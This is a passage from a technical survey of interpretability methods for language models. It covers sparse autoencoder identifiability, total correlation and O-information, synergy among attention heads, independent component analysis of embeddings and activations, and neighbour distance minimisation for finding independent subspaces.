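Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask a more modest question, which is whether two training runs on the same data find the same latents. They prove that the runs nearly agree under four conditions:

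- The reconstruction error is low.
- The directions that occur together are nearly orthogonal, so that the decoder roughly preserves the length of a code.
- The active latents vary in strength.
- The latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

The last condition can hold when latents are dependent, but it fails if two latents always fire together. It also fails if "labrador" fires only when "dog" does, because any two codes that share "labrador" then also share "dog".

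They compared autoencoders with 4,096 latents by measuring how much the sets of active latents overlapped between runs (1 means identical sets). On artificial data with randomly drawn directions, the overlap was 0.113 for a standard Top-K autoencoder and 0.997 for a version that allowed negative values, penalised overlapping directions, and used a more powerful encoder. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the same version scored 0.375, slightly below the standard autoencoder's 0.398. Allowing negative values without the other two changes gave 0.631.

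Simple classifiers read labelled concepts from the latents with an accuracy between 0.906 and 0.909 in all the versions tested, so the large differences in stability hardly affected accuracy. Runs that find the true features must agree with each other, but agreement doesn't show that the features are easy to interpret.

### When a high value is correct

Real concepts occur together, so features that detect them accurately do too. Suppose that 1% of passages mention France, 0.2% are about Paris, and 80% of the passages about Paris also mention France. Two features that detected these concepts perfectly would have a mutual information of 0.0094 bits, which is about 69% of the maximum for features with these firing rates.

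More generally, if each concept can be read perfectly from its own feature, the concepts are functions of separate features. By Austin's result from the first section, the features' total correlation is then at least that of the concepts. If a penalty pushes it below that level, at least one feature no longer identifies its concept perfectly. In the Paris example, both concepts are present in 0.16% of passages, but independent features with the same firing rates would fire together on only 0.002%.

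A high value can still be a sign of a problem. Two latents may represent the same concept, or an autoencoder may have mixed correlated features, as in feature hedging. The kinds of text in the corpus and a fixed number of active latents also contribute to the value. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to find out which latents are dependent and what each responds to. Dependence can itself be informative, and the section on ICA covers evidence that dependent components have related meanings.

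### Independence under intervention

Total correlation only measures whether features are independent in observed data. Controlling a network requires independence under intervention, which means that changing one feature affects only the concept it stands for. Features can have either kind of independence without the other. Two latents for computer code are dependent in observed data because they fire in the same documents, but switching one off may have no effect on what the other does. Conversely, two latents that fire independently may both influence the same output.

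Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether features that look separate in the data can also be changed separately. They generated 382,884 training sentences from a grammar, and labelled each one for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

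They could make two values, such as positive sentiment and science, as correlated as they liked by adding a hidden common cause. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for these sentences.

In the observed data, the latents looked well separated, since most responded to only one concept. But each concept was spread over many latents, and adding latents to a classifier kept helping noticeably until it had at least ten. Supervised classifiers, which learn from the concept labels, identified the concepts better than the autoencoders did. Correlations above 0.5 in the training data made most methods worse at identifying concepts.

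Mueller and colleagues then intervened on the latents. For each concept value, they set the latent with the largest estimated effect on it to five times its maximum in the training data. They used classifiers on the model's final layer to measure how much each concept changed. The selectivity score divides the effect on the intended value by the sum of the effects on values of the other concepts. The independence score divides the effect of a concept's own latent by the sum of the effects of the other concepts' latents. The table gives the averages for training data with correlations of 0.1 and 0.9. SSAE is a design that learns from differences between examples.

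| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

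The four concepts have eleven values in total, so each sum covers between seven and nine of them. A selectivity of 0.3 therefore means the average side effect is roughly 40% as large as the intended effect. A few latents had much better selectivity, above 1. Strongly correlated training data did not generally make the scores worse, so correlations between the concepts can't explain the side effects. Some side effects may come from the strength of the intervention, which pushes a latent far beyond its normal range.

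Mueller and colleagues also changed two latents at once. The sum of the separate effects predicted the combined effect with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The latents' effects on the output were therefore close to additive, as independent additivity requires. But the latents were not selective, so a researcher could not use them to change one concept alone.

The experiment did not measure total correlation, so it does not show how well total correlation predicts selectivity. But it shows that latents can score well on several tests of separation in observed data and still fail to have selective effects when someone changes them.

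### Redundancy and synergy

Dependence between three or more variables can be redundant or synergistic, and *Higher-Order Interactions and Their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence beyond Shannon-Information* (2022) notes that total correlation does not separate the two. Dependence is redundant if several variables carry the same information, like copies of one coin flip. It is synergistic if it appears only when the variables are considered together, as in the exclusive-or triple.

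A second measure, dual total correlation, helps to distinguish them. It starts from the joint entropy and subtracts the uncertainty that remains about each variable when all the others are known:

DTC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁, …, Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all the others).

Like total correlation, it is never negative, and for two variables both equal the mutual information. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, describe total correlation as the strength of the constraints on the variables as a group, and dual total correlation as the randomness that they share. They define O-information as the difference,

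Ω = TC − DTC.

A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative one that synergy does.

In the exclusive-or triple, any two bits determine the third, so the dual total correlation equals the joint entropy of 2 bits. The total correlation is 1 bit, so the O-information is 1 − 2 = −1 bit. The table compares this with two other sets of three fair bits.

| Three bits | Total correlation | Dual total correlation | O-information |
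|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or triple | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Two copies of one coin and a separate coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three copies of one coin | 2 | 1 | +1 |

The first two sets have the same total correlation, but studying pairs of bits would reveal all the dependence in the second set and none in the first. The contrast grows with the number of variables. A hundred copies of one coin have a total correlation of 99 bits and a dual total correlation of 1 bit. A hundred bits that are random except that their sum must be even have a total correlation of 1 bit and a dual total correlation of 99 bits. Their total correlation is about 1% of its maximum, even though the rule involves every bit.

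Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that O-information gives only the net balance between redundancy and synergy. For example, it is zero for a set that combines three copies of one coin with a separate exclusive-or triple, although the set contains both. Calculating it also requires the joint entropy of all the variables and of every set that leaves one out, so it is no easier to estimate for a whole dictionary than total correlation is. The software library *THOI* (2025) speeds up the calculation by processing many groups of variables together, which would suit small groups of latents.

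### Synergy between attention heads

Some of the dependence inside a language model may be important for its performance. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions. It recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token while a model wrote a 100-token answer. For each pair of heads, it then split the information that the current values give about the next ones into parts, including a redundant part, available from either head alone, and a synergistic part, available only from both together. Unlike O-information, this split concerns the information two variables give about a target.

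Interactions between attention heads were mostly synergistic in the middle layers and mostly redundant in the early and late layers. The same pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and among the expert modules of a DeepSeek model. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then switched off heads, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the models' predictions more than switching off heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of competition math problems, more than adding noise to random heads. Adding noise to the most redundant heads reduced accuracy the least.

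They also trained only half of the heads in a small mathematics model. With reinforcement learning, training the more synergistic half gave better results than training a random half or the more redundant half. With supervised training, the results did not differ significantly.

The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so their importance in the ablation results might come from their position instead of their synergy. Comparing them with less synergistic heads from the same layers would help to separate the two explanations. The method also reduces each head's output to a single number, and as Riedl and Rosas note, it captures only synergy between pairs.

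It is unknown whether the finding extends to the latents of sparse autoencoders. If it does, a penalty on total correlation could remove dependence that the network needs, because the penalty does not distinguish synergy from redundancy.

### What each reading supports

The table assumes that the estimate has passed the checks on shuffled data and on planted dependence.

| Reading | What it supports | What it leaves open |
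|---|---|---|
| Total correlation near zero | The features are nearly independent on this text | Whether they match concepts, and whether each can be changed separately |
| Low share of the maximum, but above zero | Separate descriptions are not much longer than a joint one | Whether many features share a synergistic rule |
| High total correlation | Some features are strongly dependent, or many are weakly dependent | Whether the cause is related concepts, duplicate features or the mix of texts |
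| High total correlation, positive O-information | Redundancy outweighs synergy | Whether some synergy is also present |
| High total correlation, negative O-information | Synergy outweighs redundancy, so studying pairs may miss much of the dependence | Whether the network uses the combinations |
| Lower total correlation after a change of features, with equal joint entropy | The separate descriptions have become shorter in total | Whether people find the new features easier to interpret |

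## Finding independent directions with independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) changes the axes of a dataset so that the coordinates become as independent as possible. It was developed to separate mixed signals. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, give the example of two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices, and ICA can recover the voices without knowing the weights. In a neural network, the neurons correspond to the microphones and the unknown features to the voices.

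Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined ICA as the search for a linear transformation that minimises the statistical dependence between the components. When dependence is measured by total correlation, ICA is the most direct way to reduce it without retraining the network. Cardoso (2022), in *Independent component analysis in the light of Information Geometry*, explains that a linear map can make the components of non-Gaussian data independent only if the data are a linear mixture of independent sources. The independent components are then those sources, apart from order and scale. Otherwise, ICA still returns a full set of components, but their total correlation stays above zero.

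### Whitening, then rotating

Most ICA methods first whiten the data, removing all correlations between coordinates and giving each coordinate a variance of 1. If the covariance matrix of the centred activations is EDEᵀ, with E a rotation and D diagonal, the whitened version of a centred activation x is ED^(−1/2)Eᵀx. After whitening, the method only has to find a rotation, which roughly halves the number of unknowns.

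A rotation leaves the joint entropy unchanged, so total correlation falls by exactly as much as the sum of the separate entropies. Among all distributions with variance 1, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. The gap between this maximum and a variable's own entropy is its negentropy, J(y). For whitened data,

TC(y₁, …, yₙ) = constant − [J(y₁) + … + J(yₙ)].

The rotation with the lowest total correlation is therefore the one whose directions are least Gaussian in total. In the uniform square from the first section, each coordinate has a negentropy of 0.176 nats. Turning the square by 45 degrees lowers this to 0.023 nats. The two coordinates together lose 0.307 nats, which equals the total correlation the turn creates.

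Sparse features are far from Gaussian, which makes them good targets for ICA. A common measure of how far a variable is from Gaussian is excess kurtosis, the average of y⁴ minus 3 for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for a variable that is usually near its mean but occasionally far from it. A feature that is on for 1 input in 256, always with the same strength, has an excess kurtosis of about 251. An equal mixture of two such independent features has half that, and an equal mixture of 768 has only 0.33. Most directions through a layer with many independent features therefore look almost Gaussian, while the direction of a single feature has much higher excess kurtosis.

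### Correlation and non-Gaussianity

*Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis* (Cardoso, 2003) extends the link between independence and non-Gaussianity to correlated data. It compares the true distribution of the variables Y with a crude approximation, a Gaussian with the same variances but no correlations. Two routes lead from the true distribution to this approximation, each in two steps, and the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the steps add up to the same total along both.

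One way is to make the variables independent first and then make each of them Gaussian. The divergences for these steps are TC(Y) and the sum of the separate non-Gaussianities G(Yᵢ), which are the negentropies from above. The other way is to make the whole distribution Gaussian while keeping its correlations, and then to remove the correlations. These steps contribute the joint non-Gaussianity G(Y) and a correlation term C(Y), so

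TC(Y) = C(Y) − Σ G(Yᵢ) + G(Y).

The correlation term is the Gaussian formula −½ log det R from the first section. An invertible linear map changes Y and its best Gaussian approximation in the same way, so it leaves G(Y) unchanged. ICA can therefore lower total correlation only by reducing correlations or by making the individual components less Gaussian.

The decomposition also gives the Gaussian formula's error on non-Gaussian data, which is G(Y) − Σ G(Yᵢ). If each variable is Gaussian on its own, the sum is zero and the error can't be negative, so the formula gives a lower bound.

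The main benefit for measuring total correlation is that G(Y) cancels when we compare two sets of axes for the same activations. The difference then depends only on the correlation matrices and the distributions of single components, which are easy to estimate. It is therefore much easier to measure how much ICA reduces total correlation than how much remains.

Whitening first is a convenient shortcut, but it doesn't always give the lowest total correlation. It forces C(Y) to be zero, whereas the decomposition weights correlation and non-Gaussianity equally, so a map that leaves slight correlations could have a lower total correlation if its components were non-Gaussian enough.

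### How FastICA works

FastICA is the algorithm behind all the studies of words and language models below. Since negentropy is hard to estimate directly, FastICA uses an approximation proportional to

[average of G(y) − average of G(ν)]²,

where ν is a standard Gaussian variable and G is now a fixed function such as log cosh. Using kurtosis would be simpler, but Hyvärinen and Oja warn that a few extreme values can dominate it. The function log cosh grows more slowly than the fourth power, so outliers affect it less. The steps are:

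1. Centre and whiten the activations.
2. Choose a random unit vector w for each component.
3. Replace each w with the average of x·g(wᵀx) minus w times the average of g′(wᵀx). Here g is the derivative of G, which is tanh for log cosh.
4. Make the vectors perpendicular again, with length 1. If they are the rows of a matrix W, this means replacing W with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the directions stop changing. Since w and −w describe the same direction, a change of sign doesn't count.

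The sign of a component is arbitrary, so researchers have to inspect both its high and its low end. Standard FastICA returns at most as many components as there are dimensions, so it can't recover every feature in a layer with superposition. When the data are not a linear mixture of independent sources, the results are just unusually non-Gaussian directions. The method aims for independent components but doesn't guarantee them, so researchers still have to measure how independent they are.

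### Image filters that look meaningful but remove little dependence

Natural images were an early test of how much dependence ICA removes. On small patches of photographs, ICA produces filters that respond to edges at a particular place and angle, much like neurons in the primary visual cortex. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured how much these filters reduce total correlation. They used about 40,000 patches of 7 × 7 pixels, in colour and in grey, to compare ICA with a random rotation of the whitened pixels and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds uncorrelated directions and orders them by variance.

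They scaled all the maps to preserve volume, so differences in total correlation came only from differences in the separate entropies. The table gives the reductions in total correlation, in bits per component.

| Step | Colour | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| From pixels to randomly rotated whitened axes | 4.07 | 3.13 |
| Further reduction with PCA | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Further reduction with ICA | 0.13 | 0.08 |

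Decorrelation accounted for almost all of ICA's reduction in total correlation. The rotation that ICA adds contributed only 3.2% of the reduction on colour patches and 2.4% on grey ones, with a similar share on larger patches. Yet this rotation is the difference between filters that look like edge detectors and random filters with no recognisable structure.

Considerable dependence also remained after ICA. Eichhorn and colleagues fitted a model in which the probability of a whitened patch depends only on its distance from the origin. This model has two parameters and does not use the filters' directions, but it fitted better than ICA's model, which assumes independent components. Its average loss was 1.67 bits per component on colour patches and 1.65 on grey ones, compared with 1.78 and 1.85 for ICA.

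A model's average loss is an upper estimate of the joint entropy, as in the section on estimators, so the ICA components still had a total correlation of at least about 0.1 bits per component in colour and 0.2 in grey. The grey figure is more than twice what ICA's rotation had removed. The dependence is mainly in the sizes of the responses. In a patch far from the origin, many filters tend to respond strongly at once, although their signs are hard to predict.

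### Components of word embeddings

A word embedding is a fixed vector that a model learns for each word from the words that tend to occur nearby. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2024) trained 512-dimensional embeddings on news and parliamentary text and applied ICA to them. Many components had a recognisable meaning. In a second set of embeddings, trained on fiction, one component was high for words about sound and another for words about animals. Words that ranked high when the two scores were multiplied included "growl", "barking" and "purr".

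Musil and Mareček measured interpretability with the word intruder test. The judge sees four words from one end of a component and a fifth from another component, and has to find the one that doesn't belong. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Most components had a meaning at only one end, so even a judge who recognised all of these meanings and guessed on the rest would score about 60%.

| Judge | Original dimensions | PCA | ICA |
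|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 31% | not tested | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 27% | 46% |

PCA components are also uncorrelated, but they scored no better than the original dimensions, so decorrelation alone did not make the embeddings easier to interpret. The gain came from the directions that ICA finds after decorrelation. In the image experiment, that step accounted for only about 3% of the fall in total correlation. Images and words may differ, but together the results suggest that the size of the fall in total correlation is a poor guide to the gain in interpretability.

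### The dependence that remains has meaning

Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, studied the dependence that ICA leaves behind in 300-dimensional word embeddings. The components have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with one another. For each pair, Oyama and colleagues calculated

E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²),

the average over all words of the product of the two squared scores. It equals 1 if the components are independent. A value above 1 means that words with an extreme score on one component tend to have an extreme score on the other as well.

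A component with "dishes", "sauce" and "fried" among its top words and another with "beer", "ale" and "brewing" had a value of 1.93. The food component and one for "statesman", "astronomer" and "philosopher" had a value of 0.99. Pairs with high values had many words that belonged to both meanings. For a pair about DNA and acids, the word that contributed most was "ribose", a sugar found in RNA. It contributed about as much as 1,600 average words, so a small part of the vocabulary can strongly affect the measure.

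Oyama and colleagues then tested whether the most dependent components were also the most closely related in meaning. For each of 100 components, they gave GPT-4o mini the top five words and asked which of two other lists was more closely related to them. One list came from the component with the highest value of E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²), and the other from a random component among the 30% with the lowest values. GPT-4o mini chose the strongly dependent component in 69% of comparisons, the weakly dependent one in 27%, and neither in 4%. When the strongly dependent component was the one with the fifth-highest value instead, the first two shares were 56.5% and 40.5%.

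The results support the previous section's point that accurate detectors of related concepts are dependent. For example, "ribose" belongs with both DNA and acids. Researchers can group related directions instead of trying to remove the dependence between them. The next section describes this approach.

E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²) is useful for finding related components, but it doesn't estimate total correlation. It covers only pairs and can equal 1 even when two components are dependent. Its scale also depends on the components' distributions. For two identical components, it equals their excess kurtosis plus 3, so the same value can indicate weak dependence between very sparse components and strong dependence between others. The value of 1.93 therefore can't be converted into bits without knowing more about the two distributions.

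### ICA on the activations of language models

ICA is harder to apply to the activations of a modern language model than to word embeddings, because FastICA often fails to converge. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, developed a procedure for three models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they collected one million activations from random positions in a varied collection of documents. The activations came from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer updates. Liu and Han made three changes to the usual method:

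- They divided each activation by its length before whitening, which they call row normalisation. This keeps a few unusually long activations from dominating the fit.
- They relaxed the convergence rule. Standard FastICA accepts a fit only when every component has settled. Liu and Han also accepted a fit in which 95% had settled, and marked the others as unstable.
- If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

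In GPT-2 Small, row normalisation and the relaxed rule together raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 out of 12.

Row normalisation puts every activation on a sphere of radius 1. The total correlation of a full set of components is then infinite if we treat them as continuous, as with the unit circle in the section on choosing features. To get a finite measurement, we would need to add noise or use fewer components than dimensions.

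#### What the components respond to

Liu and Han drew 50 settled components at random from each model and had expert annotators label them. For each component, the annotators read text with high scores, proposed a label, and tested it on new sentences that should or should not activate the component. They labelled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium confidence and 7 with low confidence, and found the other 8 unclear. A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels with new test sentences and found 121 fully supported and 6 partly supported.

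The labels range from single words, such as "after", to the language of video games and references back to one of two alternatives. Most components can evidently be described in words. But the audit covered only ICA components, so it can't show whether they are easier to label than neurons, random directions or the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text each component needs. Starting with the current token alone, they added earlier tokens until the component was again among the 15 strongest, with its original sign. They tried up to 11 tokens and averaged the results over high-scoring examples. Components with higher excess kurtosis needed less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. For example, the component for "after" had an excess kurtosis of 298 and needed only the current token, while the component for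 references to one of two alternatives had an excess kurtosis of 9.8 and needed 8.6 tokens on average.

This link makes kurtosis harder to use as a sign of interpretability. Components that respond to a single word are easier to label from a few examples than those that depend on a long passage. Selecting the components with the highest kurtosis would therefore favour simple word detectors, and could leave out components that follow the meaning of a whole passage.

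#### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Liu and Han compared ICA with other methods on two tests from SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. One of these, sparse probing, measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a category of text, such as world news, from a small number of features. Averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with large public sparse autoencoders and better than both PCA and ITDA, a dictionary method that needs little training. On one layer of Gemma, ICA also did better than smaller sparse autoencoders, so its advantage there did not come simply from having few features.

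The other test, targeted probe perturbation, switches off the features most closely linked to a category. Ideally, the classifier's score for that category falls while its scores for other categories change as little as possible. ICA did better than the public sparse autoencoders when a small or moderate number of features were switched off. With larger numbers, the autoencoders matched ICA and sometimes did better. Liu and Han caution that this test is sensitive to its settings.

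Most ICA components had a moderately similar direction in the sparse autoencoder's dictionary, but some had no close match. In an example sentence about a bank, the autoencoder's latents mostly responded to single words, while some ICA components remained active across "deposit", "check" and "cash". ICA may therefore be useful for a quick first look at a layer, but its small set of components can't replace a large dictionary.

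#### What the study leaves unmeasured

Liu and Han report how non-Gaussian each component is, but not how much dependence remains between components. Their ICA directions had much higher excess kurtosis than random directions or the autoencoders' decoder directions, which confirms that the algorithm found strongly non-Gaussian directions. By Cardoso's decomposition, this also suggests that the ICA components have lower total correlation than the same whitened activations would have after a random rotation. But kurtosis doesn't show how much lower, and the remaining dependence can't be calculated from properties of single components.

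The difference would be fairly easy to measure by estimating the entropy of every ICA component on unseen text, doing the same for a random rotation within the same whitened space, and subtracting one sum from the other. Unseen text is needed because ICA can find directions that look non-Gaussian only by chance in the data used for fitting. Calculating E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²) for every pair would then show which components remain most dependent. For 768 components there are 294,528 pairs, which is manageable with a million activations. Liu and Han have released their fitted components, so other researchers could make both measurements without refitting ICA.

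### Components for objects, positions and colours

In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) applied ICA to models that process both images and text. These models turn regions of an image into vectors called visual tokens, which pass through the same layers as words. Kitano and colleagues gave 740 photographs, without any text, to Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, then fitted 740 components to the visual tokens at each layer.

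Some components responded to objects such as broccoli or zebras, some to a position in the image, and others to a colour. To count each kind, Kitano and colleagues looked at the 100 tokens that scored highest on each component. They counted a component as selective for an object if most of these tokens showed the same kind of object, and as selective for position if they came from almost the same place.

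Components for objects were common in the early layers of all three models. In Qwen, they were rare in the later layers, where components for position became much more common. In Gemma and LLaVA, components for objects became common again in the last layers. Kitano and colleagues point out that having fewer of these components doesn't mean the model has lost the information, since it may be spread over several directions.

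Kitano and colleagues also had trouble with convergence. If a layer had not converged after 10,000 iterations, they used the solution from the iteration where the transformation changed least. Unlike Liu and Han's rule, this doesn't require a particular share of components to have settled. The main trends in Qwen still held across five random starting points in a smaller version of the analysis with 74 components.

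The components for position show why "independent" shouldn't be taken literally. A visual token comes from one place in an image, so a component for the upper left and one for the lower right should respond strongly to different tokens. A high score on one makes a high score on the other less likely, as with the latents for days of the week.

### Minimising total correlation with a nonlinear network

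Nonlinear ICA can remove dependence that no linear map can remove. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional*, trained a network with nine fully connected layers to minimise the total correlation of its outputs. A further layer whitens the outputs during training. The method calculates entropy from the similarities between samples, so it doesn't need to estimate densities.

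For N samples of one output, the calculation begins with an N × N matrix of similarities, where a pair of samples scores close to 1 if their values are close and near 0 if they are far apart. Dividing the matrix by the sum of its diagonal gives a matrix A, whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N are never negative and add up to 1. They can therefore take the place of probabilities in Rényi's entropy, a generalisation of ordinary entropy:

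H(A) = (1/(1 − α)) log₂(λ₁^α + … + λ_N^α).

Li and colleagues set α to 0.75. If all the samples are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is zero. If they are all far apart, every eigenvalue is 1/N and the entropy is log₂ N. For the joint entropy, they multiply the outputs' matrices entry by entry, so two samples count as similar only if they are similar in every output. Training minimises the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy.

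The paper also wrongly gives the sum of each output's mutual information with all the others as an equivalent objective. That sum equals total correlation plus dual total correlation, which is 3 bits for the exclusive-or triple, while total correlation alone is 1 bit. The training uses the entropies, so the error doesn't affect the results.

In simulations with three noisy image sources, the recovered sources had an average similarity of 0.89 to the true ones, compared with 0.84 for the best of 11 linear methods. The network did about as well as three other nonlinear methods on a separate test, and only partly recovered the sources from strongly nonlinear mixtures. On satellite-style images with many wavelengths, it had the lowest error for three of five materials. Li and colleagues also applied the network to natural images and brain scans, but not to language models.

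There are two obstacles to using the method on a language model's features. First, many nonlinear codes have independent components, as the previous section explained, so a low total correlation doesn't identify the true sources. Good results on simulated data must therefore also depend on the network's design and training.

The other obstacle is the number of features. As with counting patterns, the joint entropy estimated from N samples can't exceed log₂ N, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 samples. If twenty independent features each have an estimated entropy of 2 bits, their entropies sum to 40 bits, so their estimated total correlation is at least 30 bits even though the true value is zero. Larger samples raise the limit slowly, while the similarity matrix for each feature grows with the square of the sample size. For 100,000 samples, the limit is 16.6 bits and each matrix has 10 billion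 entries.

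## Splitting activation space into nearly independent subspaces

Neighbour distance minimisation (NDM) groups related directions in a language model by splitting a layer's activation space into subspaces of several dimensions each. It aims to make these subspaces as independent of each other as possible. Huang and Hahn (2025) introduced the method in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* and interpreted its objective as a way of lowering total correlation.

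### Independent subspace analysis

Signal-processing researchers have long studied the same problem under the name independent subspace analysis (ISA), which extends ICA from single components to groups. In an example from *Noninvasive Fetal Electrocardiography* (2021), electrodes on a pregnant woman pick up two heartbeats. Each heart produces several signals that depend on one another, but the mother's signals are independent of the fetus's.

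Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz set out the mathematics in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*. As in ICA, they whiten the data and then look for a rotation, but they minimise the sum of the entropies of blocks of components instead of single components. The axes inside a block stay arbitrary, because rotating them leaves the block's entropy unchanged.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, running ICA and then searching for the right grouping of its components solves the problem. *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the 'Curse of Dimensionality'* (Szabó and Lőrincz, 2007) uses this approach to find groups of unknown size. The earlier method closest to NDM comes from *Independent Subspace Analysis Using k-Nearest Neighborhood Distances* (Póczos and Lőrincz, 2005) and estimates the blocks' entropies from distances between neighbouring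 samples. Huang and Hahn do not cite this literature.

### Groups of mutually exclusive features

Huang and Hahn expect many features of a language model to come in groups of mutually exclusive alternatives. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "a", so at most one of the features for possible previous tokens is on at a time. The possible subjects of a sentence might form another group. Each group is like a variable in a computer program, which holds one value at a time.

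Features in the same group are dependent, because only one can be on at a time. Suppose a group has 20 equally common features, with one of them on for 75% of inputs and none on for the rest. Their on/off total correlation is 0.56 bits. Ideally, the groups are independent of one another, so the total correlation between them is zero. Real groups can only come close to this. For example, the current token is much more likely to be "York" if the previous token is "New".

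A network can superpose the features within a group with little interference, because they never occur together. Features from different groups often occur together, so it helps to put the groups in orthogonal subspaces. NDM looks for these subspaces.

### The algorithm

NDM needs only a large collection of activations from one layer. The numbers below are for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions.

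1. Start with an orthogonal matrix R that leaves the activations unchanged, and with 24 blocks of 32 coordinates.
2. Apply R to a batch of 128 activations and cut each result into blocks.
3. For each activation and each block, find the nearest neighbour among up to 409,600 activations, using only the coordinates in that block. An activation can have a different neighbour in every block.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent to shorten the distances to these neighbours, while keeping it orthogonal.
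5. Every few thousand steps, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks with Kraskov and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method, and divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions. Merge the pairs with the highest values above a threshold, using each block at most once and merging at most one pair for every eight blocks.
6. Stop when no pair is above the threshold, or after a maximum number of steps.

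If x⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of a rotated activation in block s, and x*⁽ˢ⁾ is its nearest neighbour there, the loss is

L = Σ average of ‖x⁽ˢ⁾ − x*⁽ˢ⁾‖,

where the sum runs over blocks.

A three-dimensional example shows why this can find the groups. Suppose the horizontal plane contains three feature directions from one group, the vertical axis contains a second group, and each activation is the sum of one feature from each. In the horizontal plane, the points lie on three lines, so each point has close neighbours. A block made of the vertical axis and one horizontal axis mixes the two groups, so its points spread over a whole plane and neighbours are farther apart.

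### How the objective relates to total correlation

As in ICA, rotating the data leaves the joint entropy unchanged. With fixed block sizes, a rotation that lowers the sum of the block entropies therefore lowers the total correlation between blocks by the same amount.

Distances to neighbours provide an estimate of each entropy, since points in dense regions have close neighbours. For a block with d dimensions,

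H(block) ≈ d × (average of ln distance) + constant.

NDM's loss leaves out both the logarithm and the factor d. The version of the estimator in Huang and Hahn's appendix also lacks the factor d. They describe the link to total correlation as heuristic and report that including the logarithm did not help in preliminary experiments.

Dropping the logarithm does little harm within a single block. For large samples, the average distance increases with the block's Rényi entropy of order 1 − 1/d. With 32 dimensions the order is 0.97, very close to the 1 that gives ordinary entropy. But when distances from different blocks are added, the loss can fall while the estimated total correlation rises. Suppose two blocks of 32 dimensions have neighbour distances of 10 and 1, and a rotation changes these to 8 and 2. The loss falls from 11 to 10. The first block's estimated entropy falls by 7.1 nats and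 the second's rises by 22.2, so the estimated total correlation rises by about 15 nats.

The missing factor d matters once merging has made the blocks unequal in size. Shortening every distance by 1% lowers the estimated entropy of a 128-dimensional block by 1.3 nats and the estimate for a 32-dimensional block by 0.3 nats. If the distances in the two blocks are equal, both changes reduce the loss by the same amount.

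Merging blocks also lowers the total correlation between them, but only by moving dependence inside the merged blocks. A fair comparison therefore needs the same block sizes before and after rotation. The constants in the entropy estimates then cancel, and the fall in total correlation is approximately the fall in each block's average log distance, multiplied by the block's dimension d and summed over blocks. For example, if all distances in GPT-2 Small became 10% shorter, the estimated fall would be 81 nats. Huang and Hahn don't report this figure, and with so many dimensions it would be only a rough estimate.

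### Recovering known groups in a toy model

Huang and Hahn first trained a small network to store 40 features in 12 dimensions and reconstruct them. The features came in two groups of 20, with the frequencies from the example above. The network placed the two groups in orthogonal subspaces, as expected.

They then ran NDM on the network's activations, without giving it access to the features. It started with six blocks of two dimensions. After 60,000 steps, each block contained features from only one group, and merging blocks then produced two blocks of six dimensions, one per group. NDM also found the right number of blocks for a network with four groups. With 160 features in 32 dimensions, or 400 in 64, the blocks matched the true groups closely but not perfectly.

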